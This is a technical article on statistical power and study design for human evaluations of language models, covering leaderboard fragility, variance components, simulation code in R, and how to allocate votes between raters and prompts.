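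In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both previews of GPT-4, and in the two removed votes, one of them had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Later papers often call this dataset "Arena 55k".

| Dataset | Votes | Votes removed to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
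| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human votes) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The Chatbot Arena result means that the two previews were practically tied. Removing three votes would also change the winner of a two-model study that ended 501 to 499, a lead too small to trust. Readers can see such near-ties on a leaderboard that shows intervals, but not on one that shows only ranks.

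Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. Its smaller size also contributes. In a two-model study with N votes, removing about 1.96 × √N votes erases a lead that is only just significant. That is 6% of 1,000 votes and 3.4% of 3,355, but only 0.8% of 57,477. A small percentage is therefore normal for a large dataset, and the percentages in the table don't measure vote quality.

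Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) repeated the test with a different search in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. On the same 57,477 votes, they needed to remove five votes or reverse three. Making a lower-ranked model overtake the one above it with no overlap between their intervals took about 13 times as many changes on average, though in several datasets this was still less than 5% of the votes.

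Both papers remove the votes whose removal changes the ranking most, so they show how fragile a ranking could be in the worst case, not how much it would vary with new votes. They also remove votes one at a time, regardless of who cast them. A study with a small panel should instead remove all of a rater's votes together, since a new study would hire different people. In the emoji audit, removing whole raters revealed a problem that the paired tests over sentences had missed.

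## How many raters and prompts a study needs

Before hiring raters, a team can work out how large its study has to be. It chooses the smallest difference between the models that it would want to detect, gets estimates of the variance components, and calculates or simulates the study's power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The team then repeats the calculation with larger variances than it expects, because the estimates are usually poor.

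### The smallest difference worth detecting

The smallest difference a study should be able to detect depends on what the team will do with the result. If a new training method doubles the cost, a win rate of 52% may not justify it, and the team can plan to detect 60%. A team choosing between two equally cheap methods might care about a win rate of 53%. Halving the difference from 50% quadruples the number of votes needed.

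Past comparisons show what size of difference between models is realistic. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes. The median lead over 50% was 32 points, but a tenth of the pairs had leads of about 8 points or less. A new study is likely to find a smaller lead than the median, because pairs with a clear winner tended to get more votes. Two models fine-tuned from the same base are also likely to be closer than two unrelated models on a leaderboard.

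To be significant at the 5% level, a lead must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed leads scatter around the true one with a standard deviation of one standard error, so 80% of them pass this line if the true lead is 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For 90% power, the multiplier is 3.24. Both multipliers assume many raters. For 80% power, a t-test on rater averages needs a lead of about 2.9 standard errors with 30 raters, 3.2 with 10, 3.4 with 7 and 5.7 with 3. The earlier study with 10 raters and 100 prompts had a standard error of 3.8 points, so it could reliably detect a lead of about 12 points, or a win rate of 62%.

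### From variances to a number of raters

Suppose the SDs are the same as in that study, 0.10 for raters and 0.15 for prompts, but each rater now judges 20 prompts that nobody else sees. The variance of one rater's win rate is:

0.01 + (0.0225 + 0.2175)/20 = 0.022

To detect a lead of 5 points, the standard error must be at most 0.05/2.8 = 0.0179, which corresponds to a variance of 0.000319. Dividing the variance of win rates across raters, 0.022, by 0.000319 gives 69 raters, who cast 1,380 votes in total. A t-test on their win rates needs two more raters.

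Under the coin-toss formula, 784 votes are enough to detect a 5-point difference. A team that relied on this formula would hire 40 raters and have about 57% power. The team would need 276 raters to detect a 2.5-point difference.

The same method works for rating scales. In the imagined study with 20 raters and 200 prompts, B led by 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.12, so the smallest detectable difference was about 0.35 points. If each rater still scored 50 of the 200 prompts, detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 63 raters.

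The formula also applies to published evaluations. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on one of its language models, describes head-to-head evaluations of 800 samples, with an average of 65 annotators per evaluation. If each sample got one vote and the annotators shared the work equally, the smallest detectable difference would be 6 points using the SDs above, compared with 5 for independent votes. It would be 8 points with a rater SD of 19 points, the upper end of the range from the short-story study.

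### The ceiling on power

Adding prompts reduces only some of the uncertainty. With ten raters, the rater variance adds 0.01/10 to the variance of the win rate however many prompts they judge, so the smallest detectable difference can't fall below 2.8 × √0.001, or about 9 percentage points. Using the multiplier for ten raters instead of 2.8 raises this minimum to 10 points. The table uses 2.8 throughout and assumes that all raters judge the same prompts.

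| Raters | 20 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.9 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 9.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0 |

Westfall, Kenny and Judd set out the general result in 2014, for experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli. When everyone responds to the same stimuli, power usually doesn't approach 100% as the number of people grows. It approaches a maximum that depends on the size of the effect, the number of stimuli and how much the stimuli vary, and this maximum can be low. The same is true with people and stimuli exchanged. For a win rate and a fixed panel of raters, the maximum is roughly:

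maximum power = Φ( lead × √raters / rater SD − 1.96 )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For a lead of 5 points and ten raters, the expression in brackets is 1.58 − 1.96 = −0.38, so the power is at most about 35%. A t-test on the ten raters' win rates would have a power of at most 29%.

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that if there are too few people, the number of stimuli required rises rapidly and can become infinite. In the example, 31 raters can't detect a 5-point difference with 80% power, however many prompts they rate. Detecting it takes more than 4,500 shared prompts with 32 raters, about 400 with 40, and about 170 with 60.

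Giving each rater their own prompts removes one of the two limits on power, because each new rater also adds new prompts. Power then approaches 100% as raters are added, but more prompts per rater still can't make up for a small panel. Power for a claim about training methods is also limited by the variation between training runs, which adding raters or prompts doesn't reduce.

Because of the ceiling, rules of thumb from psychology can also mislead. Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people and 40 words. In their main dataset, the effect of condition hardly varied between people (an SD of 5 milliseconds, against a residual SD of 149 milliseconds). Relative to the noise, raters usually differ much more than that in their preferences between models, so 1,600 ratings from three people would be far from enough.

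### Simulating a study

The formula is less suitable when raters have unequal workloads, when most ratings are at the top of the scale, or when the team plans to use a logistic or ordinal model. In these cases, the team can simulate the study by repeatedly generating data with a known difference between the models, analysing each dataset as it will analyse the real data, and counting how often the test detects the difference.

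For votes, this R code simulates the study with 69 raters:

```
hits <- replicate(5000, {
  lean   <- rnorm(69, 0, 0.10)
  prompt <- matrix(rnorm(69 * 20, 0, 0.15), 69)
  p      <- pmin(pmax(0.55 + prompt + lean, 0), 1)
  votes  <- matrix(rbinom(69 * 20, 1, p), 69)
  rates  <- rowMeans(votes)
  t.test(rates, mu = 0.5)$p.value < 0.05 & mean(rates) > 0.5
})
mean(hits)
```

Each row of the table of votes is one rater. The code draws a random lean for every rater and a random effect for every prompt, adds them to the true win rate of 55%, and simulates each vote with the resulting probability. The estimated power is about 0.79. Like the algorithm that Card and colleagues recommend, the code counts a significant result as a success only if it is in the right direction.

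Ratings need more random draws, because raters differ in leniency as well as lean:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
  draw a leniency and a lean for each rater
  draw a difficulty and a slope for each prompt
  for each rating in the planned layout:
    score = baseline + leniency + difficulty
            + (true lead + lean + slope) * x + noise
    round the score to a whole number from 1 to 5
  fit the planned model
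  record whether B's lead is positive and significant
power = share of the 1,000 runs that recorded a success
```

Here x is −0.5 for model A and +0.5 for model B, as in the earlier mixed model. With 1,000 runs, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

The team should also run the simulation with a true lead of zero. If the test then finds a winner in much more than 5% of runs, its apparent power comes partly from false positives.

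A team with pilot ratings can use the R package simr, which simulates new data from a fitted lme4 model. These lines set the lead to 0.2 points, increase the number of raters to 60 and estimate the power:

```
fixef(fit)["x"] <- 0.2
larger <- extend(fit, along = "rater", n = 60)
powerSim(larger, test = fixed("x"), nsim = 1000)
```

Power in real data can be lower than either method predicts. Brysbaert and Stevens repeatedly drew 40 people and 40 words from a dataset of 1,020 people and found an average power of 41%, while the formula predicts about 50% for the same design. A study planned to barely reach 80% power could therefore fall short.

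### What typical studies could detect

In 2020, Card and colleagues estimated the power of human evaluations in language research. They collected 117 comparisons between a new model and the best existing one, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. People judged 100 items or fewer in 69% of the experiments and gave three ratings per item in 57%. In their wider survey of human evaluations at the conference, they found one paper that used a power analysis to choose its sample size.

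To find out what such studies could detect, Card and colleagues fitted mixed models to several large sets of ratings and chose two settings for simulations. The table gives the standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns apply the 2.8 rule to a study in which three raters judge every item.

| Setting | Rater slope SD | Item slope SD | Residual SD | Detectable with 100 items | Detectable with unlimited items |
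|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| High variance | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The simulations gave similar answers. In the high-variance setting, which was typical of most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items had too little power to detect a difference below about 0.2, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even in the low-variance setting, 100 items needed at least ten ratings each to detect a difference of 0.05.

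These estimates were too optimistic for three raters. Card and colleagues counted a result as significant when its t-value exceeded 1.96. With three raters and no true difference, the t-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 19% of the time. In the high-variance setting, a t-test with the correct cut-off could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.4 or more, which is about one and a half points on a five-point scale.

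Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, corrected this by taking p-values from a t-distribution with suitable degrees of freedom. They also changed the design so that each simulated rater saw only 25 items and never saw the same item from both systems. They mainly wanted to know whether analysts lose power by treating ratings as ordinary numbers, so they generated ratings from an ordinal model and analysed them with both an ordinal and a linear mixed model.

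The ordinal model had more power than the linear model in every setting, especially when differences were small and variance was high. With 50 items, it did about as well as the linear model did with 100. In the real datasets, nine of the 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of the distance between neighbouring thresholds on the rating scale. To detect a difference of three quarters of that distance with 80% power, a study with 100 items and three ratings per item needed the ordinal model, except in the low-variance setting.

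The size of the ordinal model's advantage is uncertain. The simulated data came from an ordinal model, which favours the ordinal analysis. The ordinal package's usual p-values also rely on a large-sample approximation, while the linear model's allowed for the small number of raters. The smallest designs had only about a dozen raters, so some of the extra detections may come from a more lenient test. The ordinal model is still a sensible choice for ratings, but this result doesn't justify halving the number of prompts.

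#### Since 2021

Mei and colleagues found that papers from 2023 to 2025 still very rarely used a power analysis to choose their sample size. Larger datasets have confirmed that small samples are a problem. For *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), Liu, Fabbri and colleagues had people check which facts from a reference summary appeared in different systems' summaries. For systems one to two points apart on ROUGE-1 recall, an automatic measure of word overlap, power was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500.

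Some recent studies calculate a sample size but count every observation as independent. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment on language models that edit code. The sample size calculated from a pilot was 55 pairs of results per model. The final study repeated each of its 36 tasks 13 times, and the design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At the upper end, the 13 repeats of a task gave little more information than one. The paper acknowledges that its statistical power depends on the 36 tasks and that no calculation determined their number.

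*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests whether language models favour their own answers when they act as judges. It calculates that 114 observations, far fewer than its 620 questions, give 90% power to detect a 65% win rate. This calculation is reasonable for a claim about one particular judge, but the sample for a claim about language models in general would be the eight judges.

Automatic judges may reduce the number of human ratings a study needs. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a language model rate every output and people rate only some of them, and shows how to choose how many outputs each should rate for a target power. People would rate more of the outputs on which the model predicts their ratings poorly. This method can reduce uncertainty from differences between outputs, but it can't show what a different group of people would have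 preferred, so a study still needs enough raters.

### Where the variances come from

The best variance estimates come from a pilot with the same task, instructions and kind of rater as the main study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends a small crossed pilot when the judges are language models, and the advice suits human raters too. The estimates apply only to raters and prompts like those in the pilot.

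A small pilot estimates the rater SD poorly. If ten raters cast so many votes that chance hardly affects their win rates, and the SD of those rates is 0.10, the 95% interval for the true SD runs from about 0.07 to 0.18. The study with 20 prompts per rater would need between 54 and 136 raters. One cautious rule is to plan with the upper 80% confidence limit for the SD, here 0.13, which gives 90 raters. A pilot can also estimate the rater variance as zero, and planning with that estimate treats a rater's votes as independent.

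Cole, Abitante and colleagues (2025) argue that power simulations should account for parameters that strongly affect a study's power but are not its subject, such as the rater SD. A simple way is to draw a new rater SD from its plausible range in each run of the simulation. The resulting power is an average over that range, so the team should also check the power at the pessimistic end.

A pilot is even less useful for choosing the difference to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* suggests collecting 30 to 100 votes and using the observed lead in a formula for the required number. In its example, B wins 56% of 50 votes, so the formula calls for 731 votes to reach 90% power. But the 95% interval for that win rate is about 42% to 70%. The study would need more than 6,500 votes if the true win rate were 52%, but fewer than 70 votes if it were 70%. The formula also has no term for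 raters, so even with the correct lead it gives too few votes when the same people vote repeatedly.

#### Borrowed estimates

A team without a pilot can borrow variances from published data, but these vary widely. In the datasets that Card and colleagues analysed, the SD of rater slopes ranged from 0.02 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. When raters are the main source of uncertainty, the number needed grows with the square of this SD, so the highest value requires about 70 times as many raters as the lowest. The datasets also come from summarisation, translation and older text generators, so they may not represent raters who compare modern assistants. Howcroft and Rieser found that clearer definitions and training made raters agree more on one of these tasks, so a team can also reduce the variance.

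Even a large, fully crossed study may not report the variance needed to choose the number of raters. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate ten models' answers to the same 62 questions, giving 29,140 ratings. They attribute 41% of the variation to the model, 14% to the question, 9% to the participant and 36% to the residual. The 9% reflects differences in leniency, which cancel out in comparisons between models when everyone rates every model. Their table omits how much participants differed in which models they favoured, although the design is well suited to estimating it.

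Another table in the paper allows a rough estimate for prompts. It analyses the average score for each question and model, and its residual implies that the difference between two models varies across questions with an SD of about 0.14, close to the 0.13 and 0.14 in Card and colleagues' two settings. But this SD is an average over all pairs of the ten models. Eight of the models had nearly the same pattern of scores across questions, so the SD for any two of those eight would be much smaller.

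There is even less evidence for raters who supply preferences for RLHF. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes the intraclass correlation between different raters who share an employer or working conditions as unmeasured. This is separate from the correlation between one rater's votes. For illustration, the paper assumes a correlation of 0.1 and one judgement per rater. Under these assumptions, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 are equivalent to only 48 independent raters.

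The two correlations need different study designs. A team can measure how much individual raters differ by collecting several votes from each. To find out whether raters from the same supplier share preferences, it has to hire from several suppliers and record which one each rater came from. If it uses only one supplier, its results may not hold elsewhere, even if it hires many raters.

### Power calculated from the observed difference

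Some researchers calculate power after the study, treating the observed difference as the true one. This "observed power" depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. A result with p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and a result with a higher p-value has less. In the study with 10 raters and 100 prompts, the 55% win rate had a p-value of 0.19, which corresponds to an observed power of 26%. Every non-significant result has low observed power, even when the models are equally good, so the 26% is not evidence that B is better and the study was too small to show it.

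Observed power is misleading for significant results too. In the earlier example with a true win rate of 52%, the 10-by-100 study had about 8% power, and its significant results in B's favour showed an average win rate of about 59%. Putting 59% into the power formula gives a power of 66%, so the study would look reasonably well designed despite its low true power.

Comparing the observed difference with the smallest detectable one has the same flaw. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* notes that for an effect already tested, this comparison "restates its p-value". The observed difference exceeds the smallest detectable one, 2.8 standard errors, exactly when p is below about 0.005.

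The problem can arise when authors have to report power after a study is finished. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which presents an automatic measure of whether two legal sentences have the same meaning, includes a standard datasheet in which authors must report the statistical power of the sample. It reports a power of 0.33, calculated with Card and colleagues' script, and this figure seems to be based on the observed results of the two best measures. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) is more careful, reporting observed power only as a diagnostic and drawing no conclusions from it. The simr package prints a warning when a user requests power without first setting the effect size.

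A power calculation done after the study is still valid if the team chose the difference beforehand. If the team had decided that 5 points mattered, it could report that the 10-by-100 study had less than 30% power to detect that difference. Readers learn more from the confidence interval, because an interval of 46% to 64% includes both a lead for B large enough to matter and a small lead for A.

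## More prompts, more raters or repeated ratings

A team that can afford 1,000 votes still has to decide how many people will cast them and how many prompts they will cover. If raters share the work equally and every prompt gets the same number of votes, the variance formula for a win rate becomes:

variance of win rate = rater variance/distinct raters + prompt variance/distinct prompts + residual variance/votes

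The table applies it to seven layouts with 1,000 votes each, using the same SDs as before (0.10 for raters and 0.15 for prompts).

| Distinct raters | Votes per rater | Distinct prompts | Votes per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.1 |
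| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 |

With 100 prompts, increasing the number of raters from 10 to 50 lowers the standard error from 3.8 to 2.5 points. Using 1,000 different prompts with the original 10 raters lowers it only to 3.5. Making both changes lowers it to 2.1, with most of the improvement coming from the additional raters. Adding raters also raises the maximum achievable power. But if 50 raters all judge the same 20 prompts, the standard error is slightly higher than with the original 10 raters and 100 prompts, because 20 prompts are too few.

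Three of these layouts have ten votes per prompt, but their standard errors fall from 3.8 to 2.1 points as the number of raters rises from 10 to 50 to 1,000.

### What a new rater and a new prompt cost

The last layout is the most precise, but few teams could recruit and instruct 1,000 people for one vote each. Suppose that adding a rater costs as much as f votes, and that every rater judges their own prompts. A rater who casts m votes then costs f + m, and the variance of that rater's win rate is 0.01 + 0.24/m. For a fixed budget, the variance of the overall win rate is proportional to the product of these two amounts, which is smallest when:

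m = √(24 × f)

The 24 is the variance within one rater's votes (0.24) divided by the variance between raters (0.01). The table gives the best layout for a total budget equal to the price of 1,000 votes.

| Cost of adding a rater, in votes | Raters | Votes per rater | Total votes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 15 | 600 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 20 | 500 | 3.0 |
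| 50 | 12 | 33 | 396 | 3.8 |

Twenty votes per rater is about right if a new rater costs as much as 17 votes. A hundred would be right only if a new rater cost as much as 400 votes, which might be true of specialists who need long training. If raters' preferences have an SD of 19 points instead of 10, the variance ratio falls from 24 to about 6 and the best number of votes per rater halves.

The team doesn't need to know these costs exactly. If adding a rater costs as much as 20 votes, any panel of 15 to 33 raters gives a standard error of about 3.2 points or less. When in doubt, the team should choose the larger panel, because a t-test has a stricter cut-off with fewer raters.

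New prompts also cost money. For a fixed number of raters, two votes per prompt are better than one if a new prompt costs more than about a fifth as much as a vote. If it costs as much as a vote, three votes per prompt are best. A team that pays doctors to write its prompts may therefore want several votes on each, but there is little reason to repeat prompts taken from existing user logs, which cost almost nothing.

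### Evidence for one rating per item

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, compared psychology experiments in which all participants respond to the same targets, such as words or faces, with experiments in which each participant responds to a different set. For the same number of responses per participant, using different sets always gives more statistical power if the targets vary, because the experiment samples many more of them.

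In their example, 30 participants give 15 responses each. A crossed study needs 15 targets and a nested one needs 450. If 450 are too many to find, they suggest three groups of ten participants, each with its own 15 targets, for a total of 45. If the participants were raters and the targets were prompts, the SDs used here would give a standard error of 4.8 points for the crossed study, 3.6 for the three groups and 2.9 for the nested study.

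Steen and Markert tested the same idea on their summary ratings, in which three annotators judged each block of five documents. They sampled small nested and crossed studies from these ratings and compared the systems' average scores with those from the full study. For the same number of judgements, the nested samples were always at least as close to the full results as the crossed samples, and usually closer.

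They also simulated studies with 3 to 60 annotators, each judging five documents. With 60 annotators, a nested study covers 300 documents, while a crossed one with three annotators per document covers 100. The nested studies had more power at every size, especially with few judgements. Steen and Markert based the simulated differences between systems on their own results, so the power figures are probably too high, but this affects both designs.

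A common reason for repeating ratings is that people often disagree about single outputs. In these data, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was only 0.22 for coherence scores. Yet when Steen and Markert repeatedly split the study into halves with no annotators or documents in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96 on average. The systems differed widely in coherence, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Still, a study can rank systems consistently despite low agreement on single outputs.

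Riley and colleagues compared translation studies that had one rating per document with studies that had two ratings per document but half as many documents. They drew 100 simulated studies of each kind and size from their data. They measured stability by how often a second study reproduced the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable for both English–German and English–Chinese.

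The data had only three ratings per document, so Riley and colleagues couldn't test more. They also caution that the result may not hold for less experienced raters. All the simulated studies for a language pair drew on the same six or seven translators, so the stability figures are little evidence of what would happen with other translators.

Even with one rating per item, the same person judges every system's output for that item. In the English–German data, this arrangement was about twice as stable as assigning outputs to raters at random.

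### Evidence for many ratings per item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) recommend the opposite in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They simulated tests that scored two models by how closely they matched human ratings. They based the simulations on seven datasets, including ones of toxic comments, product reviews and hate speech. They drew model A's responses from the same distribution as the human ratings. For model B, they shifted the average response on each item up or down by a random amount.

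Their main measure was mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the mean human rating. They varied the number of items and the number of responses per item, keeping the number of responses the same for the raters and each model. With shifts of up to 0.1, the smallest total that gave a significant difference was 2,000 responses for one toxicity dataset and 100,000 for tweets about Brexit. In six of the seven datasets, it was best to divide that total into 100 responses per item, which for the toxicity data means 20 comments. With 1,000 items, a test needed at least 25 raters per item.

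A second measure, Wins, counts the items on which A is closer to the human mean than B. Homan and colleagues conclude that Wins benefits more from extra items than from extra ratings. Their detailed results only partly support this. With shifts of up to 0.1, the best number of responses per item for Wins was also 100 in six of the seven datasets. With shifts of up to 0.2, the best number was between 1 and 50, and never higher than for MAE.

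Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran similar simulations in *Forest vs Tree* for ratings in categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 responses and compared several measures. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common response matches the raters' most common response. Total variation is the distance between the model's whole distribution of responses and the raters' distribution. The table shows the smallest budget at which each measure gave a significant difference, and how that budget was divided between items and responses per item.

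| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 × 1 | about 8 × 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 × 1 | about 6 × 80 |
| Offensive language, 21 countries | 1,250 × 2 | about 7 × 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 × 1 | about 6 × 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 5 × 100 | 1 × 240 |

When the metric is accuracy, it is therefore better to collect one or two responses on each of many items, except when there are 12 categories. Many responses on very few items work better for total variation.

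A layout with one item can work in a simulation because A is a perfect copy of the raters and B has added errors, so almost any item will show which is better. Real models each do better on some prompts than on others, so the result of a test with eight prompts would depend heavily on which eight the team chose. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their results on newly collected data because it would cost too much.

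The best number of responses also depends on how a team defines reliability. For total variation, the layouts with the lowest p-values had 40 to 240 responses per item, but those with the narrowest confidence intervals had one to eight. Extra responses mainly increased the measured difference between the models, which lowered the p-value even though the interval was wider.

Neither set of simulations tracks individual raters across items, so a layout with eight comments and 120 responses each represents about 960 different people. Tracking raters across items increased the budget needed in the later bootstrap study by Pandita and colleagues.

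### Why the results differ

Riley and colleagues, like Steen and Markert, had people score the systems' outputs directly to estimate an average difference between systems. In the simulations by Homan, Pandita and their colleagues, the human ratings define the right answer, so extra ratings make that answer more precise. A model scores well by coming close to it.

One rule explains both results. Collecting K ratings per item instead of one leaves 1/K as many items, which multiplies the standard error by √K. Repeating ratings is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the difference between the models on a single item, relative to its standard deviation, more than √K times as large.

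This can't happen when people judge the outputs directly. Ignoring differences between raters, a single vote on a prompt has an SD of √0.24, or 0.49. The average of ten votes has an SD of √(0.0225 + 0.2175/10), or 0.21, because extra votes reduce the residual but not the differences between prompts. The SD per prompt is then 2.3 times smaller, but it would have to be √10, or 3.2, times smaller to make up for having a tenth as many prompts.

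Distance from a human standard can reveal a difference between two models that have the same average response. Suppose individual responses to an item have an SD of 0.2, and model B's average is 0.1 too high on some items and 0.1 too low on others. These shifts cancel out over many items, so B's overall average is the same as model A's. Only the models' distances from the raters' mean on each item can show that A is better.

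| Responses per item | A's average distance | B's average distance | SD of the difference on one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.240 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.100 | 0.03 |

With one response per item, chance makes both models look far from the standard and almost hides B's error. With 100 responses per item, the difference between the models is more than 30 times as large relative to its SD as it is with one. A factor of ten would be enough to offset having 100 times fewer items, so ten items with 100 responses each would separate these models much better than 1,000 items with one response each.

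Dorner and Hardt (2024) show in *Don't Label Twice* that using human labels as the standard isn't enough to make labelling items repeatedly worthwhile. They consider two classifiers that answer yes or no, and a test set in which each label has a somewhat better than even chance of being right. They prove that, for a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the more accurate classifier. They found the same for smaller budgets in a numerical check of nearly five billion combinations of settings.

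With a fixed number of labels, it is usually better to compare two classifiers on many items labeled once than on a third as many labeled three times. Wrong labels shrink the expected difference in accuracy between the classifiers, and taking the majority of three labels partly restores it. If each label is correct with probability q, the majority vote increases the difference by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. The factor would have to be √3, or about 1.73, to make up for having a third as many items. Dorner and Hardt note exceptions, such as when new items are expensive.

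Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that one to five raters per item are often too few and that a benchmark often needs more than ten. This is reasonable advice for a team that wants to test whether a model reproduces the range of human opinion, or whether an automatic judge matches people's ratings. But a team that asks people to choose between the outputs of two fine-tuned models has no reference set of human ratings that more raters would make more precise. Homan and colleagues say that their method could be adapted to direct ratings by using a different measure, but they don't test this.

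A direct comparison needs many votes on each prompt if the team wants results for individual prompts, such as which ones divide people most. Even with ten votes on a prompt, the win rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

### Keeping a small overlap

If no two raters share a prompt, the team can still calculate a valid win rate and standard error from the raters' averages, but it can't measure how often raters agree. It also can't separate differences between prompts from the residual, so it can't predict the standard error of a later study in which raters share prompts. In a study with rating scales, it can't separate a prompt's difficulty from its rater's reaction to it.

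A team can avoid these problems by having several raters judge some of the prompts. Suppose 50 raters cast 20 votes each, with 16 on prompts no one else judges and four on shared ones. If five raters judge each shared prompt, the study has 800 prompts with one vote and 40 with five. The table compares this layout with others that have 50 raters and 1,000 votes. The last column gives the approximate standard error of the estimated correlation between two votes on the same prompt. For this layout, the standard error is about 0.09.

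| Votes on shared prompts | Distinct prompts | Standard error of the win rate (points) | Standard error of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.10 | No estimate possible |
| 200 | 840 | 2.14 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 600 | 2.20 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.30 | 0.03 |

Sharing a fifth of the votes hardly affects the standard error of the win rate but gives only a rough estimate of how much prompts differ. Sharing half gives a more useful estimate and adds only a tenth of a point to the standard error, so it is a good choice for a team that plans further studies.

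The team should spread the overlap over many prompts. If all 50 raters judged the same four prompts along with 16 of their own, those four would account for a fifth of all votes, and the standard error would rise to 2.6 points. If the team needs everyone to judge the same few prompts, for example to check that the raters understood the instructions, it can leave those votes out of the win rate, and the standard error is then 2.2 points.

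An analyst can compare two raters who share no prompts if other raters link them. In Riley and colleagues' English–German study, each rater shared documents with only four of the other six, but the remaining pairs could be compared through raters who overlapped with both. In the layout with 40 shared prompts, random assignment gives each rater direct comparisons with up to 16 others, which is normally enough to link the whole panel.

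The team should also show some raters the same pair of answers twice, some time apart and with the sides switched, because overlap between raters doesn't measure how consistent each person is. The team should choose both the shared and the repeated prompts at random, since agreement on unusually easy prompts would overstate agreement on the rest.
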